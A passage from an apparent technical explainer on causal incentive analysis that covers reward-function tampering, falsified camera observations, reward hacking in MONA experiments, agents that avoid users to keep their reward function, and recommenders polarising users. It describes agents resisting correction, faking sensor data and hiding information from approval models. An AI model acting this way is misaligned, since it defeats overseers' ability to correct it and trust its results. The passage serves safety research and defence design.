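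*The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention in a way that distinguishes the two cases in which the agent works despite a control incentive. Roughly, an agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing all of them would make some alternative policy at least as good as the one it chose, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. For an agent that works, the alternative is to tamper with the reward function.

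- If the replacement always pays 0.5, tampering would still earn only 0.5 if the task were certain to be done, and 0 if the original function were certain to remain. With both guarantees it would earn 1, as much as working. The agent therefore intends both to finish the task and to keep its reward function.
- If the replacement pays 2 only for a finished task, a guarantee that the task would be done is enough to make tampering better than working. The agent intends to finish the task. Keeping the original function is a side effect.

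An intention to keep the reward function may be harmless when that function is correct. In the gridworld, the reward function starts out incorrect, and an agent that keeps it has to avoid the user. An incentive can therefore be unsafe even if it favours leaving the reward function alone.

### When every state already earns the maximum

Everitt and colleagues' exception is easiest to test with a different original reward function. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and the original function gives 1 whether or not the agent does the task. No replacement can raise the agent's reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to install one.

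The agent may still have a control incentive on its reward function. Suppose the replacement function always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent gets 1 by working and 0.5 by tampering, so it works. If only the function changed to the replacement, the agent would get 0.5 instead of 1, so it has a control incentive, which is again an incentive to leave the function unchanged. If the replacement also always gives 1, the function makes no difference whether the agent works or tampers, and the incentive is absent.

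The exception is therefore correct for goals that require an increase in reward, but not for the formal control incentive. That incentive disappears if every reward function the agent could install also gives the maximum reward in every state.

A reward function that meets the exception is of little use as a safety measure, because it rewards an unfinished task as much as a finished one and so gives the agent no reason to do the task. The exception also cannot arise in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, because an empty goal area earns 0 under every parameter setting, while some other states can earn more.

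A reward function can keep the task by giving the maximum reward only when the task is done, as the original function from the one-step model does if all rewards are capped at 1. If working always succeeds, the control incentive is absent, because replacing the function with one that always gives 1 earns the agent no more than working does. If working finishes the task only 90% of the time, its expected utility is 0.9, while tampering still earns 1, so the agent tampers. The control incentive is then present too, because the agent would earn 0 if the original function were restored with the task undone.

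The exception rules this out because it requires the agent to earn the maximum reward in every state. An agent that earns the maximum even when it fails gains nothing by protecting itself against failure. But if it earns the maximum only when it succeeds, even a small chance of failure can make tampering worthwhile.

When working always succeeds, a small penalty can break the tie in favour of working, as it did for the recommender that could show addictive content. A penalty for choosing to tamper does not introduce a control incentive, but a penalty that applies whenever the replacement is running does.

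### Parameters that change only on certain squares

The agent can always tamper in the one-step model, but in the gridworld it can change a parameter only by stepping on one of the two parameter tiles or visiting the user. When it is more than one move away from all three squares, the next parameters equal the current ones whatever it does. The arrow from the action to the next parameters is then inactive, which is a case of context-specific independence.

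It would be a mistake to conclude that an agent far from the tiles has no incentive to tamper. Its action still affects its next position, and from there it may be able to reach a tile. With three or more time steps, the diagram contains paths such as

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3,$$

where $S_2$ includes the agent's position after the first action. An agent two moves from a tile can use this path even though its first action cannot affect $\Theta_2$.

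A corridor with a single tile, five moves from where the agent starts, shows how distance matters. The original function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends working and 0 for each step it spends walking or standing still. Reaching the tile permanently replaces this function with one that gives 2 per step whatever the agent does, beginning with the step in which it arrives. An agent that walks straight to the tile and stays there gets 0 for each of the first four steps and 2 for each step after that. Starting to walk later would lower the total, so the best plan is either to work throughout or to set off at once.

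| Steps in the episode | Total from working | Total from walking to the tile | Optimal plan | Total if only the reward function changed | Control incentive on the reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Work | 4 | Absent |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | Work | 8 | Present |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Either | 12 when working, 0 when walking | Present |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | Walk | 0 | Present |

The table treats the whole plan as one decision. "If only the reward function changed" means the reward function at every step is the one the other plan would have produced. In the six-step episode, for instance, the agent would earn 1 for each of its first four steps of work and 2 for each of the last two, for a total of 8.

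Limited access removes the incentive only in the four-step episode, where the agent cannot reach the tile in time. The diagram still has a path from the actions through the parameters to the rewards, but given the agent's starting position, no sequence of actions can make every arrow on such a path active. In the six-step episode, the agent can reach the tile, but going there yields less reward than working, so the agent works even though the incentive is present. In the eight-step episode, the two plans yield equal reward, and the incentive remains because the reward function makes a difference under both.

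To analyse the same corridor one action at a time, suppose that in the ten-step episode the agent always walks towards the tile after its first action, and then stays there. The best first action is to start walking immediately, which gives a total of 12, compared with 11 if the agent works for one step first.

The agent has no control incentive on the parameters immediately after its first action, because they are the same whatever it does. It does have one on its position. If it walked on the first step but was still five moves from the tile, as it would have been had it worked instead, it would reach the tile one step later and earn 10 instead of 12. After four moves, the agent is next to the tile and has a control incentive on the next parameters, because it would earn nothing for the rest of the episode if its fifth move did not change them.

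An analyst who checks only whether the current action can change the next parameters would therefore miss the incentive during the first four moves of a plan to tamper. The analyst can avoid this error by also checking the agent's position, or by treating the whole policy as one decision. To show that limited access removes the incentive, the analyst has to show that the agent cannot reach a state where it can tamper while there is still reward to earn.

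Barriers that work only some of the time have a similar effect to distance. In the one-step model with the replacement that always returns 2, an attempt to tamper that succeeds with probability p and leaves the task undone either way has an expected utility of 2p. The agent therefore works if p is below 0.5. With p = 0.1, for example, tampering would get 0.2 on average, while working gets 1. The control incentive is still present unless p = 0, because a working agent whose reward function had a 10% chance of changing to the replacement would get 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 instead of 1.

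If a more capable agent raised p from 0.1 to 0.6, it would start tampering, with an expected utility of 1.2, even though the diagram and both reward functions stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues mention isolating or encrypting the reward process as defences, but they do not expect these to keep working as agents become more capable. They therefore look for ways to remove the goal of tampering, for example by having agents judge the future by their current reward function.

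## Falsifying observations when reward depends on the action history

An agent can collect unearned reward by falsifying the information its reward function receives, without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that stops driving once it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering with an observation as moving its relationship to the features that matter for the task outside the range the designers intended. Putting a photograph in front of a camera is tampering, even though the camera still shows exactly what is in front of it. Ordinary changes in what a sensor shows, such as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something new, don't count.

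*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds sensor faults into simulated robots. In one case, a legged robot gets a bonus of ten times the contact force when it hits the ground hard at speed, which imitates a motion sensor failing under impact. A standard learning algorithm trained with the bonus earned less reward, not counting the bonus, than one trained without it.

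### Fake diamonds on the camera

In another gridworld by Everitt and colleagues, the agent again has to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the agent and its reward function both rely on a camera that shows only four squares above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, for example 1 per diamond at each step.

Two special squares change what the camera shows. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible squares, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, so Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures that the agent tapes to its lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

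A standard agent gets the most reward by taping up four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. If all four visible squares lie in the goal area, it earns 4 per step, whereas it can earn only 1 per step with the grid's one real diamond. Suppose the faking plan takes 12 steps to complete, pushing the real diamond into place takes 2, and neither plan earns anything before then. Faking then earns more in any episode of at least 16 steps.

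In the diagram, the observation $O_t$ depends on the state $S_t$ and on the observation process $\Theta^O_t$, which here records the pictures on the lens. The first action can therefore affect the next reward in two ways:

- $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, by moving the real diamond
- $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, by adding a fake one

Both paths end with the arrow from the observation to the reward. Deleting that arrow would block the reward for faking, but it would also stop the real diamond from affecting the reward.

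An agent that shares a camera with the reward function loses information it may need later if it falsifies the observations. Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function have separate observations. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) models such a case, in which the agent observes the full state but a human evaluator scores it on a partial view of what it did. The agent can then raise its score without doing better on the true objective. Even with a shared camera, the agent loses little in the gridworld, since it can walk to the goal area without looking if it knows the layout.

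### A reward for one sequence of moves

One remedy is a history-based reward, which may depend on every observation and action so far:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t).$$

For the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues suggest a function that gives reward only if the agent takes one step up, then steps right, then stops. These moves push the real diamond into the goal area. The function does not use what the camera shows.

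The diagram for history-based rewards has an arrow from each observation to the reward, even though this reward function depends only on the actions. Because of these arrows, the graphical test still flags the path through the observation process.

We can test whether the incentive is present by giving the agent a choice between two fixed plans. The honest plan is up, right, stop. In the faking plan, the agent tapes four fake diamonds to the lens and goes to the goal area, leaving the real diamond outside. We assume that the camera shows the goal area at the end of both plans and that the episode is long enough that setup time doesn't matter. The table gives the reward per step once each plan is complete.

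| Reward function | Honest plan | Faking plan | Optimal plan | Reward if only the observation process changed | Control incentive on the observation process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 for each diamond on camera | 1 | 4 | Faking | 0 | Present |
| Pays 1 for up, right, stop | 1 | 0 | Honest | 1 | Absent |
| Pays 1 if the agent has avoided both special squares and the camera shows exactly one diamond in the goal area | 1 | 0 | Honest | 0 | Present |

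The fifth column shows the nested counterfactual, in which the agent carries out the optimal plan but the lens is as the other plan would have left it. If the reward counts diamonds, a faking agent with a clear lens would earn nothing, because the goal area is empty. If the reward is for the actions up, right, stop, an honest agent would earn 1 even with four fake diamonds on its lens, so the incentive is absent.

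The agent would still have no incentive to falsify its observations if it could also use policies that check the camera before each move. Fake pictures might cause such a policy to choose worse moves, but the fixed plan would still be optimal, and it does not rely on the camera. The agent would have the incentive if the designers forced it to step right only when the camera showed a diamond there, because its first move would then affect its reward through the camera.

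The result-checking reward depends on both the camera and the record of moves, which shows whether the agent has visited a special square. The agent does best by not falsifying its observations. It still has a control incentive, but the incentive is to keep the camera accurate, because four fake diamonds on the lens would cut the reward from 1 to 0.

Rewarding the agent for the moves up, right, stop removes its incentive to fake diamonds, but it also removes its incentive to gather them, which the table does not show. If the diamond started somewhere else, the agent would make the same moves and earn the same reward without touching it. Under the reward that checks the result, the agent has a control incentive on the diamond's position, because it would earn nothing if the diamond stayed outside the goal area.

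### Removing a path or neutralising it

Everitt and colleagues say that history-based rewards differ from their other remedies for reward tampering. The others all keep a sensitive variable off the paths that the agent optimises, either by judging the future with the variable's current version or by basing reward on a hidden variable that the agent cannot influence. Removing a path works whatever functions relate the variables in the diagram. A history-based reward leaves the path in place, so it depends on a reward function that gives the agent nothing to gain by tampering.

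The distinction depends partly on how detailed the diagram is. An analyst who knew that the designers would reward only up, right, stop, and that the agent would fix its moves in advance, could delete every arrow leaving the observations, which would remove the flagged path. The reward that checks the result does use the camera, so its arrow has to stay, and only a calculation can show that tampering does not increase the reward.

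A small change in the reward function can reverse the result of that calculation. Suppose the function counts the diamonds on camera but gives zero reward if it detects a visit to a special square, and that it misses the agent's visits with probability m. The honest plan yields 1 per step and the faking plan yields 4m on average, so faking is better whenever m is above 1/4, even though the causal diagram is the same for every m above zero.

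History-based rewards do not generally prevent an agent from tampering with the reward function itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original function cannot withhold reward once a replacement is running. But designers can combine history-based rewards with remedies for reward function tampering.

### When such a reward exists

The gridworld solution is an instance of a general claim by Everitt and colleagues. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids this kind of tampering. A deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action after each history, so the record of observations and actions determines whether the agent has followed it so far. The reward function gives reward until the agent first deviates from the policy, for example to tape up fake diamonds, and none after that.

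In general, computing this reward requires the observations, because they determine which action the policy prescribed, but that alone does not give the agent an incentive to keep them accurate. If someone else taped a picture to the camera lens, the agent could take whatever action the policy prescribes for the false view and still collect its reward. The agent has an incentive to keep the camera accurate when the reward depends on the result that the camera shows.

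The argument goes back to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). They argue that if the set H of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended is not empty, a function that gives reward every few steps exactly when the history belongs to H makes intended behaviour optimal. Requiring only that H is not empty can be too weak if H includes only histories in which the task succeeds. When a push moves the diamond nine times in ten and the agent has one try, H contains successful histories but no policy produces one every time. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a policy that reliably produces histories in H.

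Neither version of the argument shows how to find the reward function. Leike and colleagues warn that, in practice, a learned reward model may be unable to represent the function, need too much feedback to learn it, or generalise badly. Everitt and colleagues object more fundamentally that a function that rewards only a single policy isn't useful, because programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

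### What a usable reward needs

Designers want a reward function that identifies when the task is complete, so the agent can look for efficient ways to complete it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when the history makes success clear, which gives it a reason to produce histories that reveal what it has done. This works only if some possible histories do reveal it.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's belief about the state instead of on the raw observation. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty. In the gridworld, the lens starts clear and the agent can clear it again, so keeping track of the real diamond helps a model predict future observations. The reward function must still interpret those beliefs correctly. A belief contains no more information than the history behind it, so a history-based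 reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can.

A designer can also reward individual steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes process supervision, which rewards each step, from outcome supervision, which gives only the total reward for the whole sequence. The reward for up, right, stop is an extreme form of process supervision, since only one action earns a reward at each step.

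*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that process rewards lead to the best outcome if an action that is worse for the outcome never ranks first, or ties for first, on cumulative process reward. A score based only on the latest record can miss earlier evidence and so fail this condition. The paper also describes a way to add step rewards without changing which actions are optimal under the outcome reward. But if the outcome reward counts the diamonds a camera shows, the plan to fake the camera's view remains optimal after the step rewards are added.

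Learned step scores have weaknesses of their own. As *VeriGate* (2026) notes, agents can exploit systematic errors in the models that produce them.

Even scoring each step well may not be enough if training still maximises the total score. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. The model earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but overly simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

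Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) removes paths from the agent's causal diagram. It trains each action only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's approval, which estimates how useful the action will be later. Later rewards are therefore not part of that action's objective. According to the MONA paper's theorem, a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. The claim about the ordinary agent is too strong, because the proof relies on the graphical test of Everitt and colleagues, which shows only that the agent's diagram allows these incentives.

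In another of the paper's experiments, a gridworld with a camera, the ordinary agent does have an incentive to tamper. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera shows a box entering the hole, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives a limit of 50 steps, so the step penalty can never cancel the reward for the second box.

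Heath reports, using results released with the original paper, that ordinary training produced reward hacking 91.5% of the time. MONA with ideal approval produced none, and its agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. However, Farquhar and colleagues computed the ideal approval from a policy that already behaved as desired, so one could object that they could have just programmed that policy. They partly answer this by proving that MONA, given approval based on an expert's policy, earns at least as much reward as the expert and may earn more.

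Heath also tried approval learned from examples. The best calibrated run showed no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so short training may explain the poor performance.

MONA's protection weakens if approval depends on an action's actual consequences. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, and Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a second, fixed model made from the summaries. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because basing approval on those decisions had restored a path from the action through its consequences to the reward. MONA also offers no protection when a single action is enough to cheat, as when a model writes code that hardcodes the answers the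 tests expect.

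## Preserving a reward function that later decisions depend on

An agent gains from installing a more generous reward function only if the new function will score its results. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that agents that can rewrite their own code should score simulated futures with their current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call such systems current-RF (reward function) agents. At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over later steps, whereas a current-RF agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. Because $\Theta_k$ is already in place when the agent acts, the action cannot change the reward function used to choose it.

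A current-RF agent may be able to change the reward function that guides its later actions, because at each step it uses whatever function is then in place. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, such an agent might push rocks into the goal area and then, after the user corrects its reward function, clear them out to make room for diamonds. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its present function, so that its later actions serve that function too. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies it to almost any goal, since an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it.

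Everitt and colleagues use the term "TI-considering" (TI stands for time inconsistency) for agents that account for changes to their reward function when they plan. In the gridworld, the optimal TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, keeps its faulty initial reward function and gathers rocks.

### One agent as two players

To draw this situation, Everitt and colleagues treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game. With three time steps there are two decisions. Player 1 chooses $A_1$ and judges every outcome by $\Theta_1$. Player 2 observes the state $S_2$ and the function $\Theta_2$, chooses $A_2$, and judges outcomes by $\Theta_2$. Writing $R_3^1$ for player 1's reward at the third step, the flagged path is

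$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1.$$

Player 1's action, such as walking around the user, affects which reward function player 2 will have. That function affects what player 2 does, player 2's action moves the objects, and player 1's own reward function scores the result. No arrow leads directly from $\Theta_2$ to $R_3^1$, so player 2's reward function affects player 1's reward only through player 2's behaviour.

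Testing player 1's decision for a control incentive requires fixing player 2's policy. Hammond, Fox and colleagues explain in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) that fixing a policy turns a decision node into an ordinary chance node. Player 1's specified model therefore includes player 2's policy as well as the rules of the grid. The information link $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ then counts as an ordinary arrow, and the graphical test flags $\Theta_2$.

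### Strategic relevance

The flagged path runs through someone else's decision, so player 1 may need to know how player 2 will choose. Koller and Milch devised a graphical test for this kind of dependence in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003). In their example, Alice considers poisoning a tree in Bob's garden that blocks her view of the ocean. Bob can call a tree doctor if the tree looks sick. Alice needs to know Bob's policy to work out whether the tree will die. Bob does not need to know Alice's, because he can see whether the tree is sick and the poison affects its survival only by making it sick.

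A decision D strategically relies on a decision D′ if some policy for D is optimal alongside one policy for D′ but stops being optimal when only the policy for D′ changes. D′ is then called strategically relevant to D. Later versions of the definition ignore poor choices in situations that never arise.

The graphical test, called s-reachability, works as follows:

1. Add a new parent to D′, which represents the choice of policy there.
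2. Take the utility nodes that belong to the player who decides D and lie downstream of D.
3. Check whether the new parent is d-connected to any of them, given D and everything the player observes before deciding D. If it is, D′ is s-reachable from D.

In the two-player diagram, a new parent of $A_2$ has an open path through $A_2$ and $S_3$ to $R_3^1$, so player 2's decision is s-reachable from player 1's. The reverse does not hold, because player 2 observes $S_2$ and $\Theta_2$, which block every path from a new parent of $A_1$ to player 2's later reward. One can therefore solve the game backwards by finding player 2's best action for each state and reward function, then using that to choose player 1's action.

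Koller and Milch proved that s-reachability, like the test for control incentives, is sound and complete. Completeness again means only that D relies on an s-reachable D′ in at least one model with the same graph. They add that s-reachability "does not imply relevance in every MAID" (multi-agent influence diagram), because the probabilities and utilities may prevent one policy from affecting another. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues note in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) that a computer can test for s-reachability in time proportional to the size of the graph.

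The definition of "strategically relevant" has changed. The 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues defines it within one specified model. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines it by whether any parameters and policies would make one decision matter to the other. Under the 2023 definition, relevance and s-reachability always coincide, so knowing that a decision is relevant gives no more information about a particular model than the diagram does.

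### Two updates to the same function

A small version of the gridworld, with invented details, shows what a particular model can add. The current reward function gives +1 for a rock in the goal area and −1 for a diamond. The goal area starts empty, and player 2 can push in the rock, the diamond or neither. Player 1 decides only whether to meet the user. If they meet, the user updates the reward function; otherwise it stays the same. Meeting the user has no other effect.

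If player 1 avoids the user, player 2 pushes in the rock and player 1 gets 1. The table shows what happens if player 1 meets the user instead.

| Updated function | Player 2's best action | Player 1's reward | Control incentive on the later function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock +1, diamond 0 | Push the rock | 1 | Absent |
| Rock +10, diamond +9 | Push the rock | 1 | Absent |
| Rock −1, diamond +1 | Push the diamond | −1 | Present |
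| Rock −1, diamond −1 | Leave both | 0 | Present |

Updating the reward function to rock +1 and diamond 0 doesn't change player 2's choice, so player 1 gets a reward of 1 either way and gains nothing by resisting the update. Updating it to rock −1 and diamond +1 reverses player 2's choice, so player 1's only optimal policy is to avoid the user. If the later function nevertheless took the value it would have had if player 1 had met the user, player 1's reward would fall from 1 to −1.

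*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows the same threshold in simulations. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until someone presses a button. After that, it loses 2 for each petrol car and still earns 1 for each electric car. At one point, the agent can rewrite part of its reward function without reducing production. It is indifferent to raising the pre-button reward for electric cars from 1 to 1.5, because its successor would still build petrol cars, but it will not raise the reward to 2 or more. It is also indifferent to changing the post-button reward for petrol cars from −2 to 0.5, because electric cars would still earn more.

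Strategic relevance does not separate the harmless update from the harmful one. Suppose the user offers rock +1 and diamond 0. If player 2 maximises its own reward, meeting the user and avoiding the user are both optimal for player 1. If player 2 instead pushed in the diamond whenever its value was 0, player 1 would lose 2 points by meeting the user. Player 2's policy is therefore strategically relevant in this model, even though player 1 has no reason to resist the update when player 2 maximises its own reward. The definition allows any two policies for player 2, including ones that make no sense for player 2 itself.

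### Ties and the subset condition

Updating the reward function to give +1 for the rock and +1 for the diamond leaves player 2 with two equally good actions. If player 2 pushes in the diamond with probability q, player 1 expects 1 − 2q from allowing the update. Player 1 has an incentive to keep the current function unless player 2 always pushes in the rock.

Everitt and colleagues give a condition that avoids the need to know how player 2 settles ties. They count a function as preserved if the policies that are optimal for player 2 under the later function are a subset of those that are optimal under player 1's function. For a single later action in a given state, write Opt(θ) for the set of actions that earn the most under the function θ. An update from $\theta_1$ to $\theta'$ is harmless to player 1 however player 2 settles ties if

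$$\mathrm{Opt}(\theta') \subseteq \mathrm{Opt}(\theta_1).$$

The condition has to hold in every state that player 2 might face. For the update to +1 for the rock and 0 for the diamond, the old and new sets both contain only the rock. For the update that creates a tie, the old set contains only the rock but the new set also contains the diamond, so the condition fails.

The order of the two functions matters because an update that creates a tie may harm player 1, while one that removes a tie does not. If the current function were rock +1 and diamond +1, and the update changed the diamond to −1, the old set would contain both objects and the new set only the rock. Player 1 would get 1 with or without the update.

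When its successor's options are tied, the simulated factory agent assumes the successor will pick the one that is worst under the current reward function. It therefore refuses to raise the reward for electric cars to exactly 2, which would create a tie with petrol cars. An agent that expected its successor to choose petrol cars in a tie would have been indifferent to the change.

An agent with this incentive may still accept the update in return for some other gain. In another of the factory simulations, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes a term that keeps it indifferent to the button. The agent turns down four cars and accepts six. If meeting the user in the rocks example also earned player 1 a separate reward of 3, allowing the reversal would give −1 + 3 = 2, compared with 1 for avoiding the user. Player 1 would allow it, but the control incentive would remain, because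 player 1 would get 1 + 3 = 4 if it met the user and kept the old function.

### When only one later action is possible

Now suppose player 2 stands in a narrow corridor with the rock in front of it and a closed door behind it, so it can only push the rock into the goal area. Its reward function no longer affects its action, so the arrow $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ is inactive in this context, and player 1 still gets a reward of 1 even after the reversal. Player 2's policy is not strategically relevant either, because only one policy is possible, although it is still s-reachable in the diagram.

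An ordinary influence diagram does not show that the set of available actions has shrunk. Koller and Milch left such situations to future work and suggested representing them with context-specific independence. Benthall and Lujan's models instead let the feasible actions depend on the variables that precede a decision.

Player 1 lacks an incentive to preserve the reward function only if it is certain that player 2 will be in the corridor. If it assigns probability 0.9 to the corridor and 0.1 to player 2 having a free choice, allowing the reversal has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 1 for avoiding the user, so player 1 has the incentive again.

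If player 1 controls the door, it can avoid the user and get 1, meet the user and get −1, or meet the user and then shut itself in the corridor, which gives 1 because player 2 will have to push the rock. The first and third options tie for best, and both make the user's correction useless.

- If player 1 avoids the user, the door does not matter, because player 2 would push the rock anyway.
- If player 1 shuts itself in, the function does not matter, because player 2 has no choice.

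Neither the later reward function nor the door makes a difference under both policies, so player 1 has no control incentive on either. It does have one on player 2's action, because under both policies it would do worse if player 2 tried to push the diamond. An analyst who checked only the reward function would conclude that nothing was wrong. If closing the door carried a penalty of 0.1, avoiding the user would be the only optimal policy, and player 1 would again have a control incentive on the later function.

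### Three assumptions about the reward function

Everitt and colleagues claim that a TI-considering agent can have only one instrumental goal for its later reward function, which is to preserve it. The claim rests on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to missing arrows in the diagram:

- The function is private, meaning that it cannot directly affect the state. It influences the world only through the agent's actions.
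- The function is uninformative, meaning that it carries no news about how the state will change.
- The function is state-based, meaning that it scores states of the world and not the reward function in place at the time. Hudson makes a similar assumption and calls goals that satisfy it basic.

Changing the reward to +1 for rocks and 0 for diamonds gives player 1 no reason to interfere when all three assumptions hold. If any one of them fails, player 1 can have a reason to interfere, even though player 2 still wants to put the rock in the goal area.

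The reward function is not private if others can read it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Suppose a neighbour who dislikes penalties on diamonds adds a second rock to the goal area once the penalty is gone. Player 1 then gets a reward of 2 by meeting the user and 1 by avoiding them, so it has a reason to seek the update.

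The function becomes informative if the user's choice of update reveals something useful. Suppose player 2 has one attempt to push the rock through one of two gates, one of which is locked. The user knows which gate is open and sets the diamond's value to 0 if the left gate is open and to −0.5 if the right gate is open. If player 2 knows this code, it always succeeds after meeting the user, so player 1 gets 1. Without the update, player 2 has to guess, so player 1 gets 0.5 on average. Player 1 again has a reason to seek the update, this time for the information it carries.

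A penalty for changing the reward function breaks the assumption that rewards are state-based. If player 1's function deducted 0.1 whenever a different function was running, allowing the harmless update would earn 0.9 instead of 1, and player 1 would resist it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* tests a penalty of 10,000 in the car factory, which raises the offer the agent will accept from the visitor from 6 petrol cars to 5,006. The paper warns that too large a penalty would lead an agent to devote many resources to guarding its function against unlikely dangers such as meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, because even an implausible threat to alter the function would be worth giving in to.

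These assumptions limit the incentives the agent might have regarding its later reward function. Whether it has an incentive to preserve that function still depends on the available updates and on what player 2 can do.

### Agents that let updates through

Everitt and colleagues describe TI-ignoring agents for designers who care more about letting the user change the reward function than about protecting it from accidents. These agents choose each action as if their current reward function would also govern all their later actions. In the two-player example, such an agent predicts that player 2 will push in the rock whether or not the agent meets the user. It expects 1 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The diagram of its objective has no path through $\Theta_2$, so the result holds for any update, provided the reward function is private and state-based. In the original gridworld,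 the optimal TI-ignoring agent does not walk around the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

The type of agent a designer gets may depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of actions from the behaviour that actually follows them, may produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning, which calculates that value as if the best actions will follow, may produce TI-ignoring ones.

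Hudson instead changes the reward. The agent is first given the option to refuse an update without losing any reward, so it has no reason to prevent updates in ways that would lose reward. For each action, it then receives the value that action would have had if it had refused the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent receives this reward as soon as it selects the action and does not optimize for any later reward, so its later reward function cannot affect its score.

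Applied to the reversal, with an invented cost of 0.2 for walking around the user and a bonus of 0.1, the method gives these values:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the user, refuse the update | 1 | 1 |
| Meet the user, accept the update | −1 | 1.1 |
| Walk around the user, ready to refuse | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Walk around the user, ready to accept | 0.8 | 0.9 |

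The agent's best action is now to meet the user and accept the update. In Hudson's gridworld experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, while the changed reward produced agents that accepted them. The method works only if evasion reduces the agent's reward. If it didn't, an agent that walked around the user while ready to accept would also earn 1.1, and it would have no reason to prefer meeting the user. Hudson therefore advises designers to build the update channel so that disrupting it always reduces the agent's reward.

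## A recommender's influence on its users' opinions

A content recommender can raise its score by changing its users. Carey and colleagues quote a 2019 warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system rewarded for clicks may make people more predictable, then show them what it predicts they will click on. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

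The graphical test flags the user's opinion in the three-node recommender because of the path D → O → U from posts to clicks. It would flag the opinion even if posts changed the opinion of only one user in a million, or if users whose opinions changed clicked less.

### A recommender with a threshold

A specified model with invented numbers shows when the incentive exists. The user starts out moderate, and the recommender shows them either political or apolitical posts for a session.

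- Apolitical posts leave the user moderate and get 0.6 clicks each. They would also get 0.6 from a polarised user.
- Political posts polarise the user with probability p. They get 0.3 clicks each from a moderate user and 0.9 from a polarised one.

Political posts therefore earn

$$(1 - p) \times 0.3 + p \times 0.9 = 0.3 + 0.6p,$$

which equals the 0.6 from apolitical posts when p = 0.5. The fourth column of the table gives the nested counterfactual, in which the user has the opinion that the other posts would have produced.

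| p | Clicks from political posts | Optimal posts | Clicks if only the opinion changed | Control incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Apolitical | 0.6 | Absent |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | Apolitical | 0.6 | Absent |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Either | 0.6 with apolitical posts, 0.3 with political | Absent |
| 0.51 | 0.606 | Political | 0.3 | Present |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | Political | 0.3 | Present |

If p is below 0.5, the recommender shows apolitical posts, and its clicks would stay at 0.6 even if the user became polarised. If p is above 0.5, it shows political posts, and its clicks would fall to 0.3 if the user stayed moderate. At exactly 0.5, the incentive is absent because apolitical posts do as well as political ones, and their clicks don't depend on the user's opinion. A recommender trained at p = 0.5 could still learn to show political posts and polarise half its users.

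The model contains a context-specific independence, since clicks do not depend on the user's opinion when the posts are apolitical. The independence also holds in the strict sense that the function for clicks does not use the opinion in this context. For example, a background variable could take each value from 1 to 10 with equal probability, and the user could click on an apolitical post whenever the value is 6 or lower. Drawing a separate diagram for each kind of post would show this independence.

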